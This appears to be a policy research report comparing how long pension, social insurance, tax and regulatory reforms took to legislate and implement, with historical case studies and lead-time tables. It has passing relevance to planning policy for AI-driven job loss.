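The model leaves out working longer, which is an obvious response to a cut. People who can work longer would probably lose less from a surprise cut. Even so, the results suggest that the 1983 law gave some people more notice than they could use. Those born in 1960 were in their early twenties when it passed, and by the model's logic the first 15 years or so of warning did not help them. The case for long notice is strongest for cuts that affect people over 40. A new benefit for workers displaced by AI would not cut anyone's pension, so it could start without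 long notice.

### The price of waiting

When a government delays a pension reform, it loses more than the chance to give people notice. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower US deficits, has estimated how much two reforms would help Social Security if Congress enacted them in 2026, and how much they would have helped if enacted in 1995. One would extend the payroll tax, which currently applies to the first $184,500 of a worker's earnings, to all earnings. The other, called progressive price indexing, would change starting pensions, which now rise roughly with wages from one generation of retirees to the next. They would rise more slowly for the top 70 percent of earners, and only with prices for the highest earners.

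The estimates in the table are from CRFB's *Waiting To Rescue Social Security Has Weakened Our Options* and cover the retirement and disability funds combined.

| Reform | Share of the gap to 2099 closed: enacted 1995 | Enacted 2026 | Year the funds run out: enacted 1995 | Enacted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax all earnings | 90% | 65% | 2094 | 2055 |
| Progressive price indexing | 110% | 50% | Never | 2034 |
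| Both | 200% | 110% | Never | Never |

Price indexing loses more of its effect because it works slowly. It cuts benefits slightly more for each new group of retirees and leaves existing pensions unchanged, so the savings take decades to add up. Enacting it in 2026 would postpone the exhaustion of the funds by about a week. If Congress waited until 2034, even the two reforms together would postpone it by only six months.

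CRFB also gives a more dramatic comparison, in which taxing all earnings would have closed 120 percent of the gap in 1995 but would close 65 percent now. Each figure covers the following 75 years, so part of the drop comes from leaving out earlier years of surplus and adding later years of deficit. The table's comparison is fairer because both of its periods end in 2099.

As of 2026 Congress has no Social Security reform under way. Brookings' *Moving backwards on Social Security reform* (2026) reports official projections that the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032, when taxes will cover only 78 percent of benefits. If Congress lets that fund draw on the disability fund, the two will last until 2034. The long-run shortfall has grown from 1.89 percent of taxable pay in 2000 to 4.42 percent in the latest projections. Congress held two hearings on Social Security in 2025,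 and recent laws have raised some benefits and reduced the tax that goes into the fund. The senators elected in 2026 will be in office when the retirement fund runs out, but only seven of 56 candidates described on their websites how they would improve the programme's finances.

Waiting for a crisis worked in 1983, but many of the stopgaps Congress used then will not be available again. The American Academy of Actuaries calculates that the cash shortfall in 2034 will be 2.88 percent of taxable pay, compared with 1 percent in 1983. It is now too late for cuts that affect only new retirees to help much. For example, lowering future benefits for the highest earners over five years would cover about 1 percent of the 2034 shortfall.

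Phasing in a tax increase has also become difficult. To pay full benefits in 2034 from payroll taxes alone, Congress would have to raise the combined rate from 12.4 to about 15.5 percent, or about 1.55 percentage points each for workers and employers. The Academy mentions a gradual schedule of 0.1 points a year for each, which would take 16 annual steps and should have started in 2019 to finish in 2034. Congress has never raised either rate by more than 0.5 points in a year. At that pace, the increase would take four steps and would have to start in 2031. These dates are slightly too strict, since money from the early steps would build up in the fund, but they show that a more gradual increase has to start earlier.

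Presidents have tried to start earlier. Bill Clinton proposed setting aside budget surpluses for Social Security in January 1999, and George W. Bush proposed personal investment accounts in 2005. Congress didn't take up either proposal. If Clinton's proposal counts as the start of the next reform, that reform is still unfinished, with a lead time of almost 28 years so far.

Even a well-timed reform can rest on a bad forecast. Congress expected the 1983 law to keep Social Security in balance for 75 years, but it now looks likely to do so for only 49. Edwards attributes much of the difference to wage inequality. The cap on earnings subject to payroll tax rises with average wages, but top earners' pay rose much faster, so the share of all pay subject to the tax fell from 90 to 82.5 percent.

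Sweden tried to prepare its pension system for bad forecasts. Each year the authorities divide the system's assets (the value of expected contributions plus the reserve funds) by the pensions it owes. If the ratio falls below 1, pensions and workers' accounts automatically grow more slowly, without a vote, until the system is back in balance. For example, if wages grow by 3 percent and the ratio is 0.98, accounts grow by about 0.9 percent (1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094). A later parliament can still repeal the rule, and Sundén worried that people would take its first use as a sign that their pensions were in danger.

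### The Social Security Act, Medicare and Universal Credit

The original Social Security Act became law quickly. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee in June 1934, sent its proposals to Congress in January 1935 and signed the law that August. The government began collecting payroll taxes in January 1937. Under the original plan, workers would pay in for several years before monthly pensions began. Arnold notes that the 1935 law provided no retirement benefits until 1942.

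In 1939 Congress brought the first monthly pensions forward to 1940 and raised them, so that early retirees received far more than they had paid in. It could do this because it let current workers' taxes pay for current pensions, which removed most of the need for a waiting period. Brookings traces Social Security's present shortfall to generations who, like these early retirees, took out more than they put in, while Edwards blames inequality and weak economic management since 1983. The two explanations are compatible, since a programme with a large inherited debt is less able to absorb a fall in revenue.

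People who were already 65 when Medicare began also qualified without having built up contributions, and the agency that ran the programme had pension records for most of them. This helps explain how it could start so soon after the law passed. Political opposition had held up the law for most of the time since 1952.

Universal Credit, the British benefit for people on low incomes, had almost the opposite history. It replaces six older benefits and tax credits with one monthly payment that falls as earnings rise. The government published the plan in November 2010, and Parliament passed the law in March 2012. The first claims came in April 2013, after a lead time of just two years and five months, but only at one jobcentre near Manchester and only from single unemployed people with simple circumstances.

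The British government planned to move everyone on the old benefits to Universal Credit by October 2017. It had trouble with the computer system almost from the start. In 2013 it paused to rethink the programme, and the National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had already written off £34 million of software. The department then built a second system while still using the first, and the second did not reach every jobcentre until December 2018. A later timetable set March 2026 for moving the last people off the old benefits, more than eight years after the original date.

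The computing was hard because payments changed with monthly earnings, which required up-to-date information from employers. Yearly reports like Sweden's would have been far too slow. The department also had to transfer millions of people who relied on the old benefits for rent and food, and it promised those it moved that they would not lose money at the point of transfer. The scheme still made its first payments on a small scale. Such payments show that a scheme can work for some people, but a government preparing for mass unemployment also needs to know how many people it can pay. Governments that supported incomes quickly in the 2020 pandemic mostly used systems that were already running.

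### The six reforms compared

One column of the table adds earlier official work, such as the inquiry that led to the proposal, to the lead time. For Sweden and the 1935 Act, the lead time ends with the first regular pension under the new rules, although both governments collected money before then. For the 1983 law, it ends with the payroll tax increase of January 1984.

Getting a law passed varied far more in length than carrying it out. Passage took from seven months for the Social Security Act to more than 13 years for Medicare, while implementation took between nine months and four and a half years. Implementation was fastest for the 1983 law and Medicare, which both relied on existing agencies, and slowest where a government first had to collect contributions or build a new provider.

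The median lead time of the six reforms is five years by the Kaplan-Meier method. Adding the pending US reform as a seventh, unfinished case raises the median to almost seven years. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the next reform, because all six are well known and all of them started.

| Reform, start to first operation | Incubation | Enactment | Implementation | Lead time | With earlier official work | Phase-in |
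|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish pension reform, August 1992 to January 2001 | 1 year 5 months | 4 years 5 months | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 5 months | About 10 years, from the 1990 commission report | About 39 years, to 2040 |
| UK automatic enrolment, November 2005 to October 2012 | 6 months | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 11 months | 6 years 11 months | 9 years 10 months, from the creation of the commission | 6 years 6 months |
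| US amendments of 1983, May 1981 to January 1984 | 1 year 8 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2 years 8 months | Same | About 43 years, to 2027 |
| US Social Security Act, January 1935 to January 1940 | None after the proposal | 7 months | 4 years 5 months | 5 years | 5 years 7 months, from the creation of the committee | No clear end; Congress kept expanding the programme until the 1970s |
| Medicare, February 1952 to July 1966 | 9 years | About 4 years 6 months | 11 months | 14 years 4 months | 20 years 7 months, from Truman's proposal | 6 months |
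| UK Universal Credit, November 2010 to April 2013 | None after the proposal | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 9 months, from a consultation paper in July 2010 | Planned: 4 years 6 months; later timetable: almost 13 years |

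## Taxes

A government can often change the rate of an existing tax within months, because the law already defines what is taxable and the tax office already knows who has to pay. The government has to settle both when it creates a new tax or extends an existing one to new kinds of income, sales or property.

Australia and New Zealand both changed the rate of an existing tax faster than they introduced a new one. The laws for Australia's new goods and services tax received royal assent on 8 July 1999. According to an Australian Treasury notice from that day, the old sales tax on televisions, cameras and many other goods would fall from 32 to 22 percent three weeks later. The new tax started almost a year after the assent. New Zealand took nearly two years to introduce a goods and services tax, at 10 percent, in 1986. In 2010 it raised the rate to 15 percent little more than four months after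 announcing the increase.

### The US income tax and wage withholding

The United States taxed incomes during the Civil War and let the tax lapse in 1872. In January 1894 Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed a new one, and it became law that August, at 2 percent of income above $4,000. The Supreme Court struck it down in May 1895 by five votes to four. Under the Constitution, Congress had to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the majority held that a tax on income from property was direct. That requirement made an income tax unworkable, because if two states had the same population but one had half the income, residents of the poorer state would have had to pay twice the rate.

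President Taft proposed a constitutional amendment in June 1909. Congress approved it the next month, and enough states had ratified it by February 1913. President Wilson signed the new income tax law that October, and the first regular payments were due in June 1914. The lead time was 20 years and five months from the 1894 bill, or five years from Taft's proposal. The amendment took three years and eight months from proposal to ratification. Congress had waited 14 years after the Supreme Court struck down the 1894 tax before sending an amendment to the states, so the need for one explains only part of the delay.

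For decades the federal income tax reached few people, who paid it in instalments the year after they earned the money. This delay became a problem in the Second World War, when Congress extended the tax to most workers. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945, and many of the new taxpayers had no savings to pay the previous year's bill. Early in 1942 the Treasury asked Congress to make employers deduct the tax from wages, which is called withholding.

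Much of the argument was about the changeover, because workers would have owed tax on two years' income in the first year. Congress settled it by cancelling most of one year's tax. President Roosevelt signed the law on 9 June 1943, and withholding began on 1 July. Employers could start that quickly because they had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937 and a temporary wartime tax since January 1943.

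After 1943, Congress could change take-home pay by changing the amounts that employers withheld. President Johnson signed a large tax cut on 26 February 1964, and the standard withholding rate fell from 18 to 14 percent eight days later. Withholding sped up implementation but not passage through Congress, which took 13 months after President Kennedy proposed the cut in January 1963.

### How soon US tax changes took effect

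Mertens and Ravn (2010), in *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated U.S. Tax*, measured how long tax changes took to come into effect after the law was signed. They started from a history of federal tax laws by the economists Christina and David Romer, which lists 110 changes between 1947 and 2006. They kept the 70 changes, from 35 laws, that Congress had made for long-term reasons or to reduce an inherited deficit. They left out changes that responded to the current state of the economy, some of which Congress may have wanted to start especially quickly.

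Many of the 70 tax changes took effect within 30 days of signing and many others after more than 151 days, with only 18 in between. Slightly more than half took effect more than 90 days after signing, so the median lag across all 70 was only a few months. Among those slower changes, the median was six quarters.

The longest lags came mostly from schedules that Congress wrote into law. In April 1983, for instance, it scheduled a series of Social Security tax increases, the last in 1990, although employers already collected that tax and could have applied a new rate within weeks. The six-quarter median therefore reflects how much notice Congress gave and is weak evidence of how long a tax office needs to carry out a change.

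Delay also hurt the economy. Mertens and Ravn estimate that when Congress passed a tax cut that took effect later, output, investment and hours worked fell until the cut began, then rose. They also estimate that the delayed parts of President Reagan's 1981 tax cuts caused much of the recession that followed. They call this perhaps their most controversial result, since economists usually blame that recession on high interest rates.

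Almost all of these laws adjusted taxes that already existed. One exception was the windfall profit tax on crude oil, which President Carter proposed in April 1979 and signed a year later. It applied from the month before he signed it. The companies that bought oil from producers withheld the tax, and they already measured and priced every barrel. A government can therefore tax a new base quickly if a small number of companies already keep the necessary records, which is relevant to proposals for taxing AI developers.

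### One tax in three countries

A goods and services tax, also called a value-added tax, involves far more businesses. Each registered business charges the tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases. If the rate is 10 percent, a joiner who buys timber for $110 pays $10 of that in tax. If the joiner then sells a table for $330, the price includes $30 in tax, and the joiner sends the tax office the $20 difference. The customer can't claim any tax back, so they bear the whole $30.

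#### New Zealand

New Zealand's Labour Party won a landslide in a snap election in July 1984 and, according to NZHistory, inherited an alarming budget deficit, heavy overseas debt and rocketing inflation. *Politics and tax reform* (Alley, Bentley and James, 2015) describes a general consensus in the new government to rely less on income tax and more on taxing consumption. The Treasury had been looking at a value-added tax since 1982.

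The government announced the tax on 8 November 1984, to start in April 1986. Its detailed plan, in March 1985, drew 1,459 submissions, which a three-member panel reviewed. *Goods and Services Tax Bill 1985* (1985), a commentary by the tax department, Inland Revenue, shows that the bill had to settle whether a hobby counts as a business, whether a bet is a sale, and how to treat second-hand goods, bank loans and houses. Businesses with sales above $24,000 a year had to register and then file returns every one, two or six months.

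On the panel's advice, the government let the smallest businesses stay out and simplified the invoices. It also moved the start to 1 October 1986, so that people could comment on the bill as well as the plan. Parliament passed the law in December 1985.

#### Australia

An Australian government inquiry, the Asprey committee, recommended a value-added tax in January 1975. A few years later, Treasurer John Howard announced a study of a consumption tax, but Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser effectively ruled one out soon afterward.

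The next government tried in 1985. Tilley (2021), in *1985 reform of the Australian tax system*, reports that officials chose a simpler tax on retail sales mainly because a value-added tax would have taken too long to set up before the next election. The government published the plan on 4 June and took it to a national summit on 1 July. Business groups rejected it because it came with new taxes on capital gains and on perks such as company cars. Welfare groups opposed any shift towards taxing consumption, and the state premiers did not support the plan. Prime Minister Bob Hawke dropped the consumption tax that week.

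The opposition leader, John Hewson, proposed a 15 percent goods and services tax in November 1991. Paul Keating, who had fought for the 1985 tax as treasurer, became prime minister the next month. He campaigned against Hewson's tax and won the 1993 election.

Howard, by then leader of the opposition, said in 1995 that he would "never ever" introduce such a tax. Howard changed his mind in government, as Tilley recounts in *2000* (2021). On 5 August 1997 the High Court ruled that a state levy on tobacco was unconstitutional, which threatened about $5 billion a year in state revenue. Howard announced a tax taskforce eight days later.

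Under the taskforce's plan, published on 13 August 1998, the states would receive all the revenue from a 10 percent tax if they abolished nine taxes of their own. Howard narrowly won an election on the plan, and the states and territories signed an agreement in April 1999. The government lacked a majority in the Senate, so in May it agreed to exempt basic food in return for the votes of a small party, the Democrats. Parliament passed the laws on 30 June 1999, and the tax began a year later. During that year, the tax office sent staff out to help businesses prepare, and the government set aside $500 million to help smaller businesses upgrade their records.

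The failed attempts saved later reformers some work. In 1991 the Treasury built a model of how Hewson's plan would affect prices, and Keating's government used the model to attack the plan. Officials later adapted it to design the 1998 plan. The team that drafted the new law also included a tax adviser who had worked on Hewson's plan.

#### India

India's constitution let the states tax most sales of goods and the central government tax manufacturing and services. A single tax on goods and services therefore required a constitutional amendment. An official task force recommended the tax in July 2004, and in February 2006 the finance minister announced that it would start in April 2010. A committee of state finance ministers did not publish its first discussion paper until November 2009.

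The government introduced an amendment in March 2011, but it lapsed when that parliament ended in May 2014. The states feared losing revenue and had reason to doubt promises of compensation. According to *The GST Saga* (2024), by India's Ministry of Finance, the central government had not paid them what it owed for an earlier cut in another sales tax. A new government agreed to pay those arrears and in December 2014 introduced a new amendment that included five years of compensation. The ministry's *One Nation-One Tax* (2021) says the compensation guaranteed each state revenue growth of at least 14 percent a year.

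Parliament passed the amendment in August 2016, and the president approved it in September, after half the states had ratified it. A council of central and state finance ministers then met 18 times in ten months to settle the details. The central government has a third of the votes and the states have two thirds, and a decision needs three quarters. The central government can therefore block any proposal, but it needs five eighths of the states' votes to pass one. In practice, the council decided everything by consensus.

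India's goods and services tax began on 1 July 2017, less than three months after Parliament passed the main law. But implementation had started by 2013, when India set up a company to build the tax's computer system.

#### Why the lead times differ

| | New Zealand | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal | November 1984 | January 1975 | July 2004 |
| Final plan or bill | November 1984 | August 1998 | December 2014 |
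| Start of the tax | October 1986 | July 2000 | July 2017 |
| First proposal to start | 1 year 11 months | 25 years 5 months | 12 years 11 months |
| Final plan to start | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Whose agreement the government needed | A single chamber in which it had a majority | The Senate, and eight states and territories | Both houses, half the states for the amendment, then every state for its own law |

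New Zealand took 692 days to get from the final plan to the first day of the tax, and Australia took 688. Britain announced its value-added tax in March 1971 and introduced it in April 1973. Two years therefore looks like a reasonable allowance for legislating and setting up a tax of this kind once a government has a plan that can pass. New Zealand's government reached such a plan four months after it came to power, while Australia reached one more than 23 years after the Asprey report.

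New Zealand's government had no second chamber or states to persuade, and its ministers agreed with one another. It also faced an economic crisis. Three countries are too few to show how much of its speed came from the crisis and how much from its simple institutions.

The number of vetoes does not fully explain how long reform takes, as Tompson also found. India needed more consents than Australia and took half as long. Australia's two failed attempts ended before any Senate vote, one because of interest groups and the other because of an election. Money finally won over the states in both federations. Ted Evans, who headed the Australian Treasury in the 1990s, thought the most important step was the suggestion to make the new tax a state tax.

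Australia's deal with the states also made its tax hard to change. Any change to the rate needs the agreement of all nine governments as well as Parliament, and the rate is still 10 percent. A government can change a tax rate quickly only if it hasn't agreed to give others a veto.

### The minimum tax on multinational companies

In July 2013 the OECD published a plan to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. The plan didn't include a minimum tax, which the countries in the project didn't officially agree to explore until January 2019. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a rate of 15 percent for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

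Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. It pays €5 million there, and Germany collects a top-up of roughly €10 million, bringing the total to about 15 percent. If Germany doesn't collect the top-up, other countries where the group operates can collect it instead. The low-tax country can also claim it first by introducing its own minimum tax. Once enough countries take part, the others lose revenue by staying out, so the tax can work without every country joining.

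Governments had planned to start the tax in 2023. The European Union needed all its members to agree, and objections from Poland and then Hungary delayed agreement until December 2022. Most EU countries applied the tax to profits from the beginning of 2024, and the first returns were generally due by the end of June 2026.

The US Congress never adopted the tax, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. A year later the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. Those groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The minimum tax is therefore in operation, but it covers much less than it did in the 2021 agreement.

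### The six tax reforms compared

The lead times in the table end when businesses began to charge the tax for the consumption taxes, when the first regular payments fell due for the US income tax, and when the first returns fell due for the minimum tax. The median lead time by the Kaplan-Meier method is seven years and five months, compared with five years for the pension and social insurance reforms. Averaging the two middle cases in each group instead gives medians of about ten and six years, respectively. These too are well-known cases that all eventually started. Five of the six took a year or less to implement. The exception is the minimum tax, under which companies have up to 18 months after the end of their first year to file.

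| Reform, start to first operation | Incubation | Enactment | Implementation | Lead time | With earlier official work | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax, January 1894 to June 1914 | None after the proposal | 19 years 8 months, including the law struck down in 1895 | 9 months | 20 years 5 months | Same | None |
| US wage withholding, March 1942 to July 1943 | None after the proposal | 1 year 3 months | 3 weeks | 1 year 4 months | Same | None |
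| New Zealand goods and services tax, November 1984 to October 1986 | None after the proposal | 1 year 1 month | 10 months | 1 year 11 months | About 4 years, from the Treasury's first work in 1982 | None |
| Australian goods and services tax, January 1975 to July 2000 | 23 years 6 months, including the failures of 1985 and 1993 | 11 months | 1 year | 25 years 5 months | About 28 years, from the announcement of the Asprey inquiry in 1972 | None for the tax; states dropped some of their old taxes later |
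| Indian goods and services tax, July 2004 to July 2017 | 1 year 7 months | 11 years 1 month | 3 months, with the computer system begun earlier | 12 years 11 months | About 17 years, from the first official discussions in 2000 | No fixed end; petroleum products left for later |
| OECD minimum tax, January 2019 to June 2026 | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 2 months, to the EU's directive | 3 years 7 months | 7 years 5 months | 12 years 11 months, from the 2013 plan | Unfinished; US groups largely exempt |

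## Regulatory agencies and the rules they write

When a legislature creates a regulator, it often leaves much of the detail to the new agency, whereas a tax law usually specifies what people owe. The agency then has to write rules before it can enforce them. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves many technical details to standards written after the law passed. A government without a regulator therefore needs time to found the agency and then more time to write each rule.

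### Founding the agency

In 1880 Peter Collier, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, recommended a national law against adulterated food and drugs. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills over the next 25 years. President Theodore Roosevelt asked for a law in December 1905, and the Senate passed a bill in February 1906, a few days before the publication of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants. The scandal over the book helped to get the bill through the House. Roosevelt signed it on 30 June, and it took effect the following January. Popular accounts credit the novel for the law, but chemists, state officials and women's clubs had been arguing for one for a quarter of a century.

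The 1906 law did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace it, with the support of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the bill stalled in Congress for four years. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. That November the agriculture secretary recommended requiring companies to get a licence before selling a new drug. Congress added to the bill a requirement that companies show evidence of safety before sale, which took effect when President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938.

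The reform took five years from the 1933 bill. The safety requirement took seven months from the secretary's recommendation, but Congress already had a bill and an agency ready to enforce it.

Britain's path to an embryo research regulator began in July 1978 with the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Four years later the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In July 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days old. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research altogether, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time.

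The government published its plans in November 1987, and the law passed on 1 November 1990, after the Commons had voted by a large majority to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing clinics and laboratories in August 1991. Before then, the Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body had set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics from 1985 but had no legal power. The delay gave scientists time to win the argument for research, and the voluntary body provided some supervision of clinics in the meantime.

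The idea for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came from an article that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published in the summer of 2007. The financial crisis of 2008 led the Obama administration to propose the agency in June 2009. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and it opened a year later with staff and powers from several existing agencies. It had no appointed director until January 2012, so until then it could not use its new powers over lenders that were not banks. The agency has also proved easy to disrupt. In February 2025 its acting director told the staff to stop nearly all work.

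| Reform, start to first operation | Incubation | Enactment | Implementation | Lead time | With earlier official work | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law, 1880 to January 1907 | About 25 years | 7 months | 6 months | About 26 years | Same | None |
| US drug safety law, June 1933 to June 1938 | None after the proposal | 5 years | None for new drugs | 5 years | Same | 1 year for most other provisions |
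| UK embryo research regulator, July 1984 to August 1991 | 3 years 4 months | 3 years | 9 months | 7 years 1 month | 9 years 1 month, from the creation of the committee | None |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, June 2009 to July 2011 | None after the proposal | 1 year 1 month | 1 year | 2 years 1 month | Same; about 4 years from Warren's article | 2 years 6 months, to the main mortgage rules |

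In all four cases, the regulator started work within a year of the law, but a regulator can open long before its most important rules apply. Dodd-Frank required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans. The CFPB finished the detailed rule in January 2013 and gave lenders another year to comply, so the check became compulsory four years and seven months after the administration proposed creating the CFPB.

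Britain avoided most of that second wait by putting the 14-day limit in the law itself, as Congress had done with drug safety in 1938. Congress took another route in 1970, when it created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate safety in most US workplaces and gave it two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual procedure. Most of those standards have never changed, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. As a result, some employers who follow the latest industry standard are technically breaking the law.

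### How a US agency writes a rule

Most US federal rules go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. The table follows a typical OSHA standard, using the steps and estimates in GAO's 2012 study. The time limits for White House review come from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), and those for taking effect come from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

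| Step | What happens | Known times |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agency asks for information or lists the rule on its public agenda | Earlier work can take years and usually goes uncounted |
| Evidence | Staff assess the risk, the costs, and whether each affected industry can comply | At least 1 year to prepare an industry survey and get it approved; about 8 months for a small-business panel, if the rule needs one |
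| White House review | Officials check the draft and send it to other departments | Generally up to 90 days |
| Proposal and comment | The agency publishes the draft, takes comments and usually holds hearings | No single limit |
| Final draft | Staff answer the comments, revise the rule and send it for a second White House review | Generally up to 90 days for the review |
| Publication | The agency publishes the final rule | Usually at least 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 for a major rule; opponents have 60 days to challenge an OSHA standard in court |

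OSHA's standards took 93 months on average, 54 of them before the proposal and 39 after. Two White House reviews of 90 days each would account for only about six of those months. Reviews in 2024 tended to take roughly two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025), an annual survey from a think tank that campaigns against regulation. But formal review may not account for all of the delay the White House causes. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that rules can also slow down when White House officials get involved informally or when agencies do extra work to prepare for them, and that nobody has data on either.

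OSHA spends much of its time on a standard gathering evidence. Courts have held that it must show a significant risk to workers and show that employers in each industry can comply. To collect this evidence, its staff or contractors visit workplaces, usually only with the employer's permission. OSHA's political heads typically stay about three years, so an average standard takes longer to develop than two of them serve, and a new head often has new priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 staff on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, compared with the usual five, and work on several other standards suffered. OSHA finished the rule a year after proposing it, and Congress then cancelled it.

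### What the averages cover

For a 2012 study, GAO examined all 58 standards, new or substantially updated, that OSHA considered significant and issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO measured the time from OSHA's first published request for information or advance notice to publication of the final rule. If OSHA had published neither, GAO counted from the standard's first appearance on OSHA's agenda. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

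The times varied widely around the average. Ten standards took less than three years, and 12 took more than 12 years. Going by these cases, someone who wanted an 80 percent chance of having a standard ready would have had to allow about 12 years, although half of the standards took less than eight.

Twelve of the standards began before 1981 and could be in the sample only if they were still unfinished that year, which pushes the average up. They averaged more than 12 years, while the other 46 averaged six and a half. The study also left out standards that were still pending in 2010, which pulls the average down. One of these was the standard for silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and did not issue until 2016.

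The average time to complete a standard rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 months for those finished in the 1990s, then fell to 91 months in the 2000s.

OSHA is an unusually slow regulator. The 2009 GAO study covered 16 rules, which took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. Four rules each came from the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auditors chose them at random from the major and other significant rules that selected offices had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, but the sample does not represent the whole government.

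| Agency | Average time for its four rules |
|---|---|
| SEC | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years |
| EPA | 5 years 6 months |
| FDA | 7 years |

With four rules per agency, one slow case can add a year or more to an average. The start dates are also the agencies' own best estimates. A rule on light-truck fuel economy, for instance, drew on decades of earlier work. Still, the gap between the SEC and the FDA is large, and the size of the rules doesn't explain it, since some minor rules took as long as major ones. The White House did not review SEC rules at the time, which may explain a few months of the six-year gap but not the rest.

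Broader figures from the following decade are somewhat lower. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, reports that economically significant rules took an average of 2.4 years, based on more than 20 years of data. The average rose to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. Those were the last two years of a presidency, when agencies tend to finish more rules, so part of the rise could come from agencies clearing a backlog.

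An analysis in The Regulatory Review, an online publication, looked at 361 major rules and found that they took almost twice as long when the agency extended the comment period. The 88 rules with extensions took a median of 795 days, a little over two years. The extra weeks for comments can't explain most of that difference. Agencies probably grant extensions mainly for rules that are already complicated or disputed.

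### Do deadlines make agencies faster?

Congress or a court had set a time frame for nine of OSHA's 58 standards. Those nine took about 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100, but the deadlines may not be the reason for the difference.

For at least three of the nine standards, however, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps. The best-documented case is a standard to protect health workers from infected needles. In November 2000 Congress gave OSHA six months to make specified changes to the standard and waived the normal procedure. OSHA published the revised standard in January 2001, but it had been working on the subject since September 1998, so the deadline could have affected only the last ten weeks of a 28-month process. The waiver and the earlier work probably mattered more.

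Congress may also set deadlines mainly where the evidence is already strong or the public alarmed. Courts could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, since they tend to intervene after an agency has been slow. Nine standards are too few to separate these effects.

Larger studies suggest that deadlines help a little. *Deadlines in administrative law*, a 2008 article by Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, found that they generally speed agencies up, but that the effect is "modest". Agencies also miss many of them. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites the same research for an average overrun of 386 days, or 508 days for significant actions. It also cites a GAO count in which the EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required. The average overruns leave out the worst failures because they can include only finished actions. *Setting the Regulatory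 Agenda*, which covers rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, notes that agencies sometimes never issue the rule.

A law's wording may matter as much as its deadline. Congress can say that an agency "shall" write a rule or that it "may". The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes research on the Department of the Interior in which the median time from law to draft rule was just over a year when Congress ordered a rule, and many years when it gave the department broader discretion. Congress may give firm orders mostly when the task is simple, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, though a firm order takes no extra effort to write.

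Working faster can also lead agencies to make worse decisions. Reviewing earlier research in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, Porat reports that the EPA's economic analysis was better when the agency and the White House had more time, and that the FDA approved more drugs it should have rejected when it worked to deadlines. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* finds that agencies write rules faster when lawyers, economists and technical experts work together from the start, but that courts seem more likely to overturn rules finished quickly. For example, OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months and set new limits for more than 400 air contaminants, but a court threw out all the limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each contaminant posed a significant risk.

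### Emergency rules

A US agency can skip the proposal stage if it finds "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It then usually publishes an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and asks for comments afterwards. GAO's 2026 report found that in the non-pandemic years from 2013 to early 2025, agencies issued two to 10 major rules a year without a prior proposal. During the pandemic they issued 55 in response to COVID-19. Congress can also grant the exemption. In March 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to write rules for a new loan programme without the usual notice, and lenders began taking applications a week later.

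These rules mostly responded to obvious emergencies. OSHA has had much less success with dangers that are harder to prove. It may issue a six-month emergency standard if workers face "grave danger", and it did so nine times between 1971 and 1983. Courts blocked five of the nine, at least in part. In 1983 OSHA estimated that a lower limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months' exposure, but a court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA did not use the power again until 2021, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19.

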